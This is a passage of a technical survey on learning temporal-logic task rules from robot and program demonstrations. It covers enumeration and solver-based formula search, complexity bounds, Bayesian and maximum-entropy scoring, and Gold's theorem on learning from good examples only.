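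Their main example is the socket, an object through which a program communicates over a network. The program has to create the socket, prepare it, accept connections, exchange data and close it. Under a rare condition, a bug makes the example program stop without closing the socket. Most runs are still correct, so a miner can learn the rule from the program's runs and then use it to find the bug. Ammons and colleagues justify this by observing that "common behavior is often correct behavior".

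Their method has four steps:

1. A tracer records the calls that the program makes to the library.
2. An extractor collects calls that concern the same objects and gives the objects standard names. Connection 8 and connection 10 both become "x1", so that their histories look alike.
3. A learner builds an automaton from these short histories and notes how often they use each transition.
4. A filter removes the rarely used transitions, and a person inspects what remains.

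The second step amounts to choosing predicates, and an expert had to specify which parts of each call change an object and which depend on it.

Ammons and colleagues tested their miner on traces of real programs that use the copy-and-paste mechanism of the X11 window system. Under a written rule, a program that claims the clipboard must pass on the time of the event that prompted the claim. When they trained the miner on all the programs, it failed to find this rule because several programs broke it. They then added 16 programs one by one, and an expert examined every trace that didn't fit the rule learned so far. The resulting automaton closely matched the written rule. Two programs had bugs, and three broke the rule harmlessly because they used the mechanism for something other than copying and pasting. The expert still had to inspect 12 of the 16 traces.

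The assumption that common behaviour is correct is weaker for people than for programs. A released program has usually passed some tests, but Puranic and colleagues point out that the quality of a human demonstration depends on the demonstrator's expertise, and that demonstrating safely is itself a skill. People also share bad habits. If most drivers on a road go slightly over the speed limit, a miner will learn the higher speed. Other habits are harmless but not required, such as always taking the lift in an office where no rule bans the stairs. Some correct behaviour is rare, such as pulling over for an ambulance, so a filter that removes rare transitions could remove the most important part of the rule.

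People also mix tasks, for example by answering the phone while cooking. *AutoFlows++* (2026), which mines communication rules from computer chips, notes that methods from business-process mining struggle with heavily interleaved traces. Ammons and colleagues could separate two connections by their numbers, but kitchen video has none, so someone has to decide which actions belong together.

### Trying formulas from the smallest up

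Suppose a household robot should learn a rule about meals from five recorded runs, which someone has sorted into good and bad ones. At each step of a run, exactly one of three predicates is true: a for washing hands, b for eating or c for setting the table.

- Accepted: a, b; a, c, b; c, a, b.
- Rejected: b, a; c, b, a.

Demonstrations supply only accepted runs, and learning is harder without rejected ones. When both kinds are available, the obvious method is to try all formulas in order of size. Here, a negated predicate such as ¬b counts as one symbol, and the operators are X, F, G, U, "and", "or" and "if … then".

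The six formulas with one symbol are a, b, c and their negations. They depend only on the first step of a run. The runs c, a, b and c, b, a both start with c, but one is good and the other is bad, so none of the six formulas can fit.

With two symbols there are 18 formulas, each an X, F or G in front of one of those six:

- F c rejects the good run a, b, and the other five formulas with F accept every run.
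- G fails because all three predicates occur in the accepted runs, so no predicate or negated predicate holds throughout.
- X fails because the second steps of the accepted runs are b, c and a, and again nothing on the list holds for all three.

With three symbols, several formulas fit:

- ¬b U a, "not b until a". In every accepted run a comes before any b, and in both rejected runs b comes first.
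- c U a, "c until a". In the accepted runs only c ever precedes the first a, and in the rejected ones b does.
- F G b, "the run ends in b". On a finite trace, F G b is true exactly when b holds at the last step. The accepted runs end in b, and the rejected ones end in a.

So there is no single smallest formula, and the candidates disagree about new runs.

| New run | ¬b U a | c U a | F G b |
|---|---|---|---|
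| { }, a, b | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| a, b, c | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| b, a, b | rejects | rejects | accepts |

A person would probably guess that the rule is to wash your hands before you eat, but the size of the formulas gives no reason to prefer that rule. "c until a" is a candidate only because someone recorded the table-setting, and "the run ends in b" may be true only because the recording stopped when the meal began.

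When several formulas fit the recorded runs equally well, choosing between them takes more information. A learner can score each formula by how likely the demonstrator's behaviour would be under it, or ask the user about runs that some formulas accept and others reject. Roy and Huang ask the user, enumerating the candidate formulas once and then filtering them as the user answers. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) studies which sets of examples rule out all but one formula in a given class.

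In practice, enumeration tools store a row of bits for each formula on each run, with a 1 for every step where the formula is true and a 0 for every step where it is false. They compute the rows for larger formulas from the rows for smaller ones, which saves evaluating each formula from scratch.

| Formula | Run c, a, b (accepted) | Run c, b, a (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| c | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
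| c U a | 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 |

The algorithm fills in the last line backwards from the final step. It writes 1 where a is 1, or where c is 1 and the next bit of c U a is also 1. The first bit shows whether the run satisfies c U a.

If two formulas have the same bits at every step of every run, the algorithm keeps only one of them. Bathie and colleagues explain that this never loses the smallest solution, since either formula can replace the other inside a larger one. However, it can hide another formula that fits the runs equally well. On these five runs, ¬b U a and c U a have identical bits, because any step before the first a that isn't b must be c. The algorithm keeps whichever it built first, so the user never sees the other.

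### Turning the search into a logic puzzle

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, use a satisfiability solver to search for the formula. The solver takes yes-or-no variables and conditions on them, and either finds values that meet all the conditions or reports that none exist. Neider and Gavran describe the unknown formula as a diagram of n numbered nodes, each carrying one predicate or operator. In the diagram for c U a, for instance, node 1 is a, node 2 is c, and node 3 is U, which is connected to the other two.

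The solver has to fill in three groups of variables:

- Which symbol does each node carry?
- Which nodes are attached below each operator, on the left and on the right?
- At each step of each run, is the part of the formula at this node true?

One set of conditions makes the diagram a proper formula. Each node has exactly one symbol, operators apply only to lower-numbered nodes, and node 1 is a predicate. Another set makes the truth values follow the meaning of the operators. For example, if node 3 is "not" applied to node 2, node 3 is true at a step exactly when node 2 is false there. The last set requires the top node to be true at the start of every accepted run and false at the start of every rejected one.

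The algorithm runs the solver with n = 1, then n = 2, and so on until the solver finds a formula. That formula is as small as possible because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size. Neider and Gavran developed the method for runs that repeat forever, but it adapts easily to finite ones.

Requiring small formulas guards against memorising. Otherwise, the search could return a formula that spells out the differences between the good and bad runs, which would always fit but be useless for any new run. However, Neider and Gavran note that several smallest formulas can fit the same runs but mean different things, and they state no preference among them. Their program can produce further formulas on request.

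The search result also depends on how one counts symbols. Neider and Gavran count "not" as a symbol, so ¬b U a has four symbols, while c U a and F G b still have three. On the kitchen runs, a search that counts this way would stop before reaching the rule about washing hands.

### Templates

A user who knows the general form of the rule can supply a template with blanks. In "no x until y", x and y must be different predicates, so three predicates give only six candidates, and 20 give 380. On the kitchen runs, only "no b until a" fits. The template breaks the tie only by excluding other kinds of rule. If the user had supplied "the run ends in x", the search would have returned "the run ends in b", which also fits every run.

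Early software miners relied on fixed patterns. Two that Bathie and colleagues mention, Perracotta and Javert, look for sequences such as strict alternation between a and b, as in opening and closing a file. According to *Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs* (2021), Javert combines small patterns into larger rules, and the later Texada tool fills in any temporal formula that the user writes as a template. Neider and Gavran's encoding can include a template as extra conditions for the solver.

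### How the cost grows

With the three kitchen predicates and the seven operators above, there are 6 formulas with one symbol, 18 with two and 198 with three. The number then grows roughly tenfold with each further symbol and reaches about 16 million at eight. The drying rule has six symbols by this count. Listing every formula of that size is manageable, but not if the list must also include two or three such rules joined by "and".

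Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, give an upper bound for a simple enumeration without "until" or negation. With s predicates, exactly one of which is true at each step, n runs of at most ℓ steps and formulas of up to k symbols, the time grows no faster than

(4s + 20)ᵏ · n · ℓ

apart from a small term for reading in the predicates. Twice as many runs at most double this bound, whereas one more symbol multiplies it by 32 when there are three predicates, and by 60 when there are ten.

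Cleverer algorithms can't always avoid this growth. Mascle and colleagues proved that finding a smallest formula is NP-complete for most combinations of the operators X, F, G, "and" and "or", so an algorithm that always ran in polynomial time would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The problem is this hard even with only two or three predicates. It becomes easy only for very restricted languages, which can't, for example, combine F with "and". Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) proved in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* that the problem is NP-complete for linear temporal logic when the formula may contain any number of two-part operators such as "until" and "and".

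These results concern the worst case, and practical tools do better on many tasks. Neider and Gavran tested their exact search on 192 sets of simulated runs. It often ran out of time on sets with more than about 2,000 recorded steps in total, or about 200 runs of ten steps each. Their second method applies the exact search to small groups of runs and joins the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With the best settings, it finished all 192 sets in an average of 21 seconds each, but its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large.

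Bathie and colleagues' program, Bolt, enumerates formulas only up to eight symbols, then builds larger ones by joining those with "and" and "or". They tested it on 15,595 tasks with artificial runs of 16 to 64 steps and a limit of 60 seconds per task. Bolt solved 14,374 tasks, and Scarlet, the best earlier program for ordinary processors, solved 11,468. A program for graphics processors solved slightly more than Bolt on the 11,038 tasks it could handle. Bolt's lead over Scarlet was widest on tasks with one good run and many bad ones that differ from it in only a few readings. Bolt solved 304 of 500 such tasks, and Scarlet solved 3.

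In this test, a task counts as solved if the program finds any formula that separates the good runs from the bad. Bathie and colleagues compared speed and size, but they did not compare how often the formula was the one that had generated the runs. As the kitchen example shows, a fast and exact program can still return the wrong rule.

### Margins for continuous measurements

Robots often record distances and speeds, and turning these into yes-or-no predicates loses information. Signal temporal logic uses the measurements directly. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, and its operators can have time limits. For example, F[0,3] means "at some point within the first three seconds".

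The margin by which a run satisfies a formula is negative when the run violates the formula. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, Baras and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for calculating this margin. "Always" and "and" take the smallest of the margins they cover, "eventually" and "or" take the largest, and "not" changes the sign.

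Suppose a robot must always stay more than 1 metre from the wall and come within 0.5 metres of the charger in the first three seconds.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to wall (m) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Margin for the wall | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Distance to charger (m) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Margin for the charger | −4.5 | −2.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |

The wall part has a margin of 0.4, the smallest in its row, and the charger part has a margin of 0.2, the largest in its row. The margin of the whole rule is the smaller of the two, 0.2. The run therefore still satisfies the rule if every measured distance is off by less than 0.2 metres. The margin is harder to interpret if one part of the rule is in metres and another in degrees, because the smaller number then depends on the choice of units.

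The learner now has to find numbers as well as operators. Bathie and colleagues divide existing methods into those that fit the numbers in a formula whose form the user has fixed and those that also search for the form. The second kind can be slow. Gaglione and colleagues tried one such method on recordings of a robot that pushes objects, controlled by reinforcement learning policies. They sorted the recordings into four strategies and, for each strategy, searched for a formula that separated 150 runs of it from 150 others. For one strategy, a formula of size 2 took 37 seconds to find and misclassified 19.33% of the runs. A formula of size 3 took 38 minutes and misclassified 15.67%, or 11 fewer of the 300 runs.

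With thresholds, as with the kitchen runs, more than one formula can fit the same data. If the good runs never came closer to the wall than 1.4 metres and every bad run came within 0.6 metres, then "stay more than 0.7 metres away" and "stay more than 1.3 metres away" fit equally well. The two formulas are the same size, and infinitely many others have thresholds between 0.7 and 1.3 metres.

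## Scoring formulas by how the demonstrator behaved

Checking only whether formulas fit the recorded runs reveals little when all the runs are good, because "anything is allowed" fits every run and few formulas are shorter. But each demonstrator was trying to satisfy the rule. If five people cross the water on the coloured grid and all step on a brown tile before recharging, this would be a coincidence if anything were allowed, but the drying rule explains it. A learner can therefore score a formula by how probable the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator had been trying to satisfy it.

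Scoring a formula by how the demonstrator behaved requires a model of how people behave when they try to satisfy a rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) point out in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* that work on learning rules has mirrored the history of inverse reinforcement learning in how it models this behavior, with methods that adapt optimal control, Bayesian inference and maximum entropy.

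### Comparing the demonstrator with random actions

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues start from the maximum entropy model and replace the total reward of a trace with a single yes-or-no value. Let φ(ξ) be 1 if the trace ξ satisfies the formula φ, and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of the trace is then

P(ξ) = w(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z

with w(ξ) and Z as in maximum entropy IRL. Every satisfying trace gets the same boost, a factor of e^λ. The model sets λ so that the satisfying traces have a total probability of q, the rate at which the demonstrator succeeds.

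Let r be the probability that random actions would satisfy the formula, and p(ξ) the probability that they would produce this particular trace. The equal boost leaves the proportions among satisfying traces as they were under random actions, and the same holds among the others. The satisfying traces together had probability r and now have q, so each of them grows by a factor of q/r:

- P(ξ) = p(ξ) · q/r if ξ satisfies the formula
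- P(ξ) = p(ξ) · (1 − q)/(1 − r) if it doesn't

The factor p(ξ) is the same for every candidate formula, so it drops out of any comparison. If k of n demonstrations satisfy the formula, its score is

(q/r)ᵏ · ((1 − q)/(1 − r))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

with k/n as the estimate of q. When all the demonstrations satisfy the formula, this is simply (1/r)ⁿ.

Suppose five demonstrations each satisfy two formulas. Random actions would satisfy the first 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The first formula scores 10⁵ = 100,000 and the second scores 2⁵ = 32, a ratio of 5⁵ = 3,125 to 1 in favour of the first. The first scores higher because five runs that satisfy it are less likely to be luck.

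A formula can also score well when some demonstrations violate it. If only four of the five demonstrations satisfy the first formula, it scores 8⁴ × (0.2/0.9) ≈ 910, still well above 32.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also rule out any formula that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random actions would. Without this condition, if no demonstration touches lava, the rule "touch lava at some point" would score exactly as well as "never touch lava", because always failing the first rule is as far from random behavior as always satisfying the second.

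### The tightest formula wins

If every trace that satisfies formula A also satisfies formula B, random actions can't satisfy A more often than B. So when both accept the same demonstrations, A, the stricter formula, scores at least as high. In the extreme case, the score favours a formula that accepts only the recorded demonstrations.

On a floor with four directions and no slipping, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, equally likely sequences of ten moves. A formula that lists five different demonstrations accepts about one in 210,000 sequences and scores roughly 4 × 10²⁶, while a sensible rule that random actions satisfy 10% of the time scores 100,000. More demonstrations don't help, because the list can grow with them. The smallest-formula searches guard against memorising by favouring short formulas. This score does not favour them, and all candidates start out equally probable, so only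 restricting the set of candidates can prevent memorising.

Each of the 930 candidate formulas for the coloured grid is a claim that a short condition, or an implication between two short conditions, always held or held at some point. A condition contains at most two predicates or negated predicates, joined by "and" or "since". The set includes the drying rule and some odd alternatives, such as a rule that the robot should be wet before it enters lava. None of the formulas is long enough to list five routes, but that limit on how specific the answer could be was set by the person who chose the candidates.

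Calculating r exactly is a hard counting problem in general, so the algorithm uses the preference for tight formulas to limit how often it does so. It starts with "false", which no trace satisfies, and moves step by step to looser formulas. It calculates r only when a formula accepts more demonstrations than each of the slightly tighter formulas just before it, since otherwise one of those scores at least as high. This requires knowing which formulas imply which others. A logic solver worked that out, and the result can be reused on any grid with the same predicates.

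The search calculated r for 172 of the 930 candidates, took about 95 seconds and returned exactly the drying rule. In this one test, with five hypothetical demonstrations, the score picked out the right formula from several hundred, including many that make no sense. The test doesn't measure how often this would happen on other grids or with demonstrations from real people.

The score also gives every trace that satisfies the formula the same boost, regardless of how the demonstrator satisfied it. Someone who walks straight to the brown tile therefore provides the same evidence for the drying rule as someone who wanders there by accident.

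### Bad luck and bad choices

Because this score depends on the finished trace, it can't separate a poor choice from bad luck. Suppose a robot has to stay dry and can cross a stream by a bridge, which always holds, or over ice, which breaks half the time. With e^λ = 9, the model gives the three possible traces these weights:

| Trace | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, dry | 9 | 64% |
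| Ice, dry | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 32% |
| Ice, wet | 0.5 | 4% |

The model predicts that nine out of ten robots that take the ice stay dry, although the ice breaks half the time. In effect, it assumes that a robot's preference for staying dry makes the ice less likely to break.

In 2020, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia addressed this problem with maximum causal entropy, a version of the principle in which a choice can't depend on events that come after it. The calculation works backwards from the end of the run:

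1. A finished run is worth λ if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Where chance decides what happens next, the value is the average over the outcomes.
3. Where the demonstrator decides, an option with value Q gets a probability proportional to exp(Q), and the value of the whole choice is the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials.

In the example, the bridge is worth ln 9 and the ice is worth half that. The exponentials are 9 and 3, so the robot takes the bridge 75% of the time and the ice 25%. On the ice it gets wet half the time, as it should.

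Suppose a recording shows the robot falling through the ice. The fall has a 50% probability under every rule, so it doesn't affect the comparison between formulas. Only the robot's choice of the ice counts against "stay dry", because it has a 25% probability under that rule and 50% if the robot has no preference.

Kasenberg and Scheutz encountered the same distinction with their violation cost, the discounted number of steps that must be deleted for a run to satisfy the formula. They score a formula by subtracting the expected violation cost of random behaviour from that of the demonstrations. A lower score means the formula better explains what the demonstrator did. They then use genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, to search for short formulas with low scores.

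The first test had two states, one good and one bad. The agent could try to reach the good state, which worked 1% of the time, or not try. A simulated demonstrator with the rule "always be in the good state" produced three runs of ten steps. It tried every time and succeeded once. When the score used only the states that occurred, only 2 of 20 searches included the true rule among their best formulas. The other 18 returned "always false", which nothing can satisfy. When the score used the demonstrator's actions, all 20 searches found the true rule.

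In the second, harder test, a simulated cleaning robot had to vacuum until the room was clean, but its battery kept running down. None of the 20 searches with either score returned the true rule. All of them returned "the room is always clean" and "the room keeps becoming clean again". Both are simpler than the true rule, and Kasenberg and Scheutz note that "the room is always clean" leads to the same behaviour in this setting. The room was dirty at every step of the three demonstrations, so a search for formulas that fit the traces would have rejected that formula. Violation cost can identify a goal that the demonstrator pursued but never reached.

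A search that scored actions was slow, however, averaging about nine hours in the cleaning task, which has only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz did not compare their method with IRL, which they concede might easily recover suitable rewards in both tasks and would probably be faster.

### Automata from one or two demonstrations

Scoring each formula with maximum causal entropy also takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to predict how someone trying to satisfy that formula would act in every situation. This may be feasible for a few hundred candidates, but there are infinitely many automata. Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS) uses the surprising parts of a demonstration to choose which automaton to try next.

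The paper's example is an 8 × 8 version of the coloured grid, where wind pushes the robot down on one move in 32. The robot tries to move left, the wind blows it into the water, and it goes to a brown tile before heading for the charger. If the learner's current guess is "recharge and avoid lava", this detour is surprising, because the robot could have gone straight from the water to the charger. The detour would make sense if the straight route broke the true rule, so DISS labels the straight route as a rejected trace and looks for a small automaton that agrees with the label.

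Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a small automaton that agrees with all the labels so far. In the first round there are none.
2. Calculate how someone pursuing this automaton would act, and find the points where the demonstrator's choices are surprising.
3. Pick a path that leaves the demonstration at such a point, and give it the opposite label from the one the automaton gives it.
4. Decide whether to keep the new set of labels. The algorithm sometimes keeps a worse set so that it doesn't get stuck, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the best sets so far.

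The direction of the change in step 3 follows from two observations. A demonstrator's action looks more sensible if the alternatives are worse, so perhaps some successful paths that begin with an alternative should count as failures. The action also looks more sensible if it was less risky, so perhaps some apparent failures that could have followed it should count as successes.

The surprise of a demonstration is −ln P, where P is its probability under the candidate automaton. DISS searches for an automaton with a low sum of size and surprise. Including size restores the preference for simple rules, because an automaton that memorises the demonstrations needs extra states and transitions, which raise the sum.

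Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on two problems with paths from this grid. In one, DISS was given the recharging and lava rules and a single unfinished demonstration, and it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the other, it was given two complete demonstrations and no rules, and its best score improved sharply at about round 15, when it inferred that touching lava is a permanent failure. In both problems it learned that the robot must dry off between touching water and recharging. The learned automata still differed from the true one, mostly on sequences that the grid and the 15-step limit made impossible to tell apart.

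DISS found better automata in fewer rounds than two alternatives that the researchers built. One listed automata from the smallest up, and the other was DISS with random departure points. The researchers helped all three methods by removing plain tiles from the labelled traces and merging repeated colours. This is reasonable for the drying rule, but it would hide a rule about how long the robot may stay in the water.

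A person who gives only one demonstration has to be careful. In these tests λ was 10, so at a final choice between certain success and certain failure, the modelled demonstrator picks success about 22,000 times as often. If a real person visited the brown tile out of curiosity, DISS would search for a rule to explain it. Also, if two actions do the same thing and the demonstrator picked one, DISS may label the path through the other as a failure and so reject a good demonstration. To fix this, the paper proposes treating actions as equivalent until some candidate automaton distinguishes them.

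### Counting clauses instead of modelling the dynamics

All of these scores require the dynamics, which are hard to write down for a person setting a table. Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, presented a score in 2018 that does without them. Their formulas join three kinds of clause with "and":

- A condition always holds, such as keeping away from an obstacle.
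- A required subtask gets done eventually.
- One subtask stays undone until another is complete.

The prior probability of a formula depends on which clauses it includes and how it orders the subtasks. In one version of the prior, all the subtasks form a single sequence. Another allows several separate sequences, and a third allows branching orders, where one subtask must come before several others that can be done in any order.

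Each demonstration that satisfies the formula then doubles the formula's score once for every clause. A formula with three more clauses than its rival therefore gains a factor of 2³ = 8 per demonstration, or 32,768 after five. This scoring matches the comparison with random actions if each clause independently has a 50% chance of coming true by luck. A demonstration that breaks the formula cancels about four that satisfy it.

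The 50% figure is assumed for convenience and can be badly wrong. If a kitchen's layout makes people pick up the plate before the bowl 90% of the time even without a rule, ten demonstrations in that order should favour an ordering rule by only (1/0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 to 1, whereas counting clauses favours it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

Shah and colleagues tested whether rewarding extra clauses helps. In a simulated task, an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order and avoid five threats. A simpler score, which checks only whether each demonstration satisfies the formula, gave too much probability to short, uninformative formulas. The score that counts clauses was better at finding the complete rule. In a second task with five places and a partial order, the true formula was among the five most probable once the learner had at least ten demonstrations. They compared their method with TempLogIn, a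 program that searches for formulas in a form of signal temporal logic and needs bad runs as well as good ones. With three clauses, TempLogIn found none of the relevant temporal rules, and with five or ten it didn't finish within 24 hours.

The extended version, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), describes a test in which six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. Participants had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, put down every required piece, and place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl.

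With the prior that allows separate sequences, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the prior for branching orders and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had one extra rule, that the fork must be placed before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke this rule. The task didn't require this order, so the learner had mistaken a common habit for a requirement. Shah and colleagues observe that an extra ordering rule doesn't cause incorrect behaviour, and a robot that always places the fork first will set the table properly. But a monitor with the same rule would report a mistake whenever someone placed the spoon before the fork.

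The extended version also learns from bad runs. Shah and colleagues simulated 24 air-combat exercises, and an expert judged which of three objectives each one met. They then compared the learned formulas with neural networks on exercises held out from training, using the weighted F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. With the better of two priors, the formulas scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on the three objectives, and the networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48. The networks were a weak baseline because they had only learned to predict the most common outcome. The formula for "lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft" also required the attackers to release their weapons, which often happened in successful exercises but isn't part of the objective.

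### Cheaper paths as evidence

People usually want to save effort as well as follow the rule, and the scores described so far make little use of this. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes that the demonstrator minimises a quantity, such as path length, among the paths that satisfy the formula. For example, if the demonstrator wants a short path but didn't take a much shorter one that was available, that path must have broken the rule.

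The algorithm proposes the smallest formula that fits the demonstrations, then looks for a more efficient path that satisfies it. If it finds one, it adds that path as a rejected trace and searches again. This produces the bad runs that an encoded formula search needs, so nobody has to demonstrate failures deliberately.

Real demonstrations are rarely perfect, so the algorithm assumes only that a demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times the minimum for a legal path, where δ is a tolerance. Suppose a robot takes 12 steps to dry off and recharge, and the direct route takes 10. With δ = 0.1, every path shorter than 12/1.1 ≈ 10.9 steps must be illegal, so the direct route is evidence for the drying rule. With δ = 0.25, the limit drops to 9.6 steps and the direct route is no longer evidence. The learner may infer false rules from clumsy demonstrations if δ is too small, and miss real rules if it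 is too large.

Chou and colleagues can also learn where a predicate is true, such as the boundaries of a region to avoid. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard conditions for a local optimum. If a small change would improve a locally optimal path, some constraint must be blocking that change. A bend in an otherwise straight path therefore suggests the path touches a boundary at the bend.

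In one test, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles, on two different floor maps. The learner knew where everything was on each map and had to find only the formula. On one map, the most efficient route passed the coffee machine before the goal even without a rule requiring that order, so the formula learned from that demonstration omitted the requirement. On the other map, the robot doubled back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. With both demonstrations, the learner's first candidate allowed the three visits in any order. The learner rejected it after finding a more efficient path that satisfied it, and the second candidate was the true formula. A Markovian reward over positions would have to change with the floor plan, but the formula works on both maps because it refers to the mug and the coffee machine wherever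 they are.

The next test used two human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, of a seven-joint robot arm preparing a drink. The arm had to press a button on the tap, pick up the cup and take it to the customer, holding the cup within certain angles after picking it up. Chou and colleagues set δ to 0.7 because the demonstrations were far from optimal. The first two candidates let the arm press the button and pick up the cup in either order, and the third was correct. Each candidate took about 30 minutes. Both demonstrations also passed through an irrelevant region where the robot could have handed over the cup. The formula didn't mention this region, partly because passing through it didn't add to the trajectory's cost and so needed no explanation. Scoring by counting clauses would have given a rule about the region credit for each demonstration.

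In a third test, a simulated quadrotor had to visit three regions and avoid a building. From one demonstration, the learner mistook one of the regions for the building. With two or more, it found the right formula, and with all four it also recovered the weights in the demonstrator's cost function. Chou and colleagues compared their method with another, TeLEx, only on a toy problem, where the formula was known and the learner had to find the edges of the region to visit. Their method found the edges exactly, while TeLEx, which looks for formulas that the data satisfy tightly, returned different edges in different runs.

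Chou and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns a smallest formula that explains the demonstrations, if one exists in the chosen language. The proof requires a planner that always finds a more efficient path when there is one. For complicated robots, they used a faster planner without this guarantee, so it could miss a path that would have ruled out a candidate formula.

### Skill and false beliefs

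The scores fail in different ways because they make different assumptions about the person.

| Score | Assumed skill | Assumed knowledge | What happens if this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with random actions | At least as good as random | None in particular | A true rule that the person satisfies less often than random actions can't win |
| Maximum causal entropy | A success rate or λ that the user sets or estimates | How likely each outcome is | Someone who wrongly trusts the ice seems not to mind getting wet |
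| Violation cost | Keeps violations as low as possible | How likely each outcome is | Someone who thinks trying is useless seems not to want the result |
| Counting clauses | Rarely breaks the rule | None about the dynamics | Common habits can become rules |
| Cheaper paths | Within a known factor of the lowest cost | All the much cheaper paths | A shortcut that the person overlooked seems to be forbidden |

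False beliefs are harder to allow for than a lack of skill. A user can lower the expected success rate or raise δ, but neither change gives the learner information about what the demonstrator didn't know. Suppose a person walks to the charger through the hall five times, crossing a doormat each time, because they haven't noticed a side door. If 40% of the random runs that reach the charger cross the mat first, the comparison with random actions favours "cross the mat before recharging" over plain "recharge" by 2.5⁵ ≈ 98 to 1. Counting clauses favours it by 2⁵ = 32 to 1. A learner that searches for shorter paths needs only one demonstration to infer that using the side door breaks the rule, provided the door saves enough steps. Maximum entropy IRL would make a similar mistake by raising the reward for the mat.

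## Inferring prohibitions when nobody breaks them

Suppose five people demonstrate how to walk from the front door to the kitchen, and none of them enters the study. The study may be off limits, or they may have had no reason to go in. Good demonstrations contain no violations, so the learner never sees an example of what the rule forbids. The five demonstrations fit a rule that allows everything, a rule that allows only those five demonstrations, and many rules in between. A sixth good demonstration may not rule out any of the rules in between.

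### Gold's theorem

Even an endless supply of good runs may not be enough to identify a specification. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold considered a learner that receives acceptable traces one at a time, in any order and with repetitions, and eventually receives every acceptable trace. The learner names a specification after each trace and succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right one. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every specification in a class that contains all the specifications that accept finitely many traces and at least one that accepts infinitely many.

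The proof constructs a demonstrator who defeats any given learner. Let t₁ be the trace in which a robot crosses one plain tile and then reaches a charger, t₂ the trace with two plain tiles, and so on. The infinite specification accepts all of these traces. The demonstrator begins by showing t₁ repeatedly. The learner must eventually answer "only t₁", because otherwise it would fail when that is the true specification. The demonstrator then adds t₂ and repeats both traces until the learner answers "only t₁ and t₂", then adds t₃, and so on forever. Every trace in the infinite specification eventually appears, but the learner never stops changing its answer. A learner that jumps to the infinite specification early also fails, because it will be wrong about some finite specification and no further good run can correct it.

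More computing power doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how much the learner has. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, note that the theorem covers both automata and LTLf formulas. An LTLf formula can spell out any finite list of traces, and a formula such as G ¬red accepts infinitely many traces.

The theorem doesn't apply if there are only finitely many candidate rules. The learner can then discard every candidate that rejects a good run and choose a tightest one from the rest, meaning one for which no other remaining candidate accepts a strict subset of its runs. Once the demonstrator has shown enough runs, only the true rule and looser ones are left, so the learner chooses the true rule. For bans on single colours, the learner starts by banning red, blue, brown and yellow, and drops a ban when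 a good run touches that colour. This works only if the demonstrator eventually touches every permitted colour, but people on an errand have no reason to do that.

The proof also needs a demonstrator who can hold back t₂ for as long as necessary. But if people choose among acceptable runs at known rates, the absence of some runs is evidence that they are prohibited. For example, if brown tiles were allowed and 30% of runs crossed one, the chance of 20 runs all avoiding brown would be 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008. Gold's learner also has to find exactly the right rule, whereas a robot can often manage with an approximate one, because wrongly avoiding a tile it has no use for does no harm.

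### Tight rules of limited size

In 2018, Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed a way to learn automata from good runs alone, and Roy and colleagues extended it to LTLf formulas. The user sets a maximum size, and the learner looks for a tightest formula within that size that accepts all the demonstrations. The size limit keeps the learner from memorising the demonstrations, and because it prefers tight formulas, it avoids returning "true", which accepts everything.

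The search starts from "true" and tightens it step by step:

1. A solver proposes another formula within the size limit. It must accept all the demonstrations and reject at least one run that the current formula accepts.
2. If the proposal accepts nothing that the current formula rejects, it is strictly tighter and replaces the current formula.
3. Otherwise, the program constructs a run that the proposal accepts and the current formula rejects. It labels this run as bad, so the solver can't make the same proposal again.
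4. The search ends when the solver finds no further proposal.

The solver can fully compare two automata with up to n states each, because if they differ, they differ on some trace of at most n² steps. For formulas of size 10, the corresponding limit is 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps. Roy and colleagues therefore considered only runs of up to eight steps in their tests, so the resulting formula may not be the tightest.

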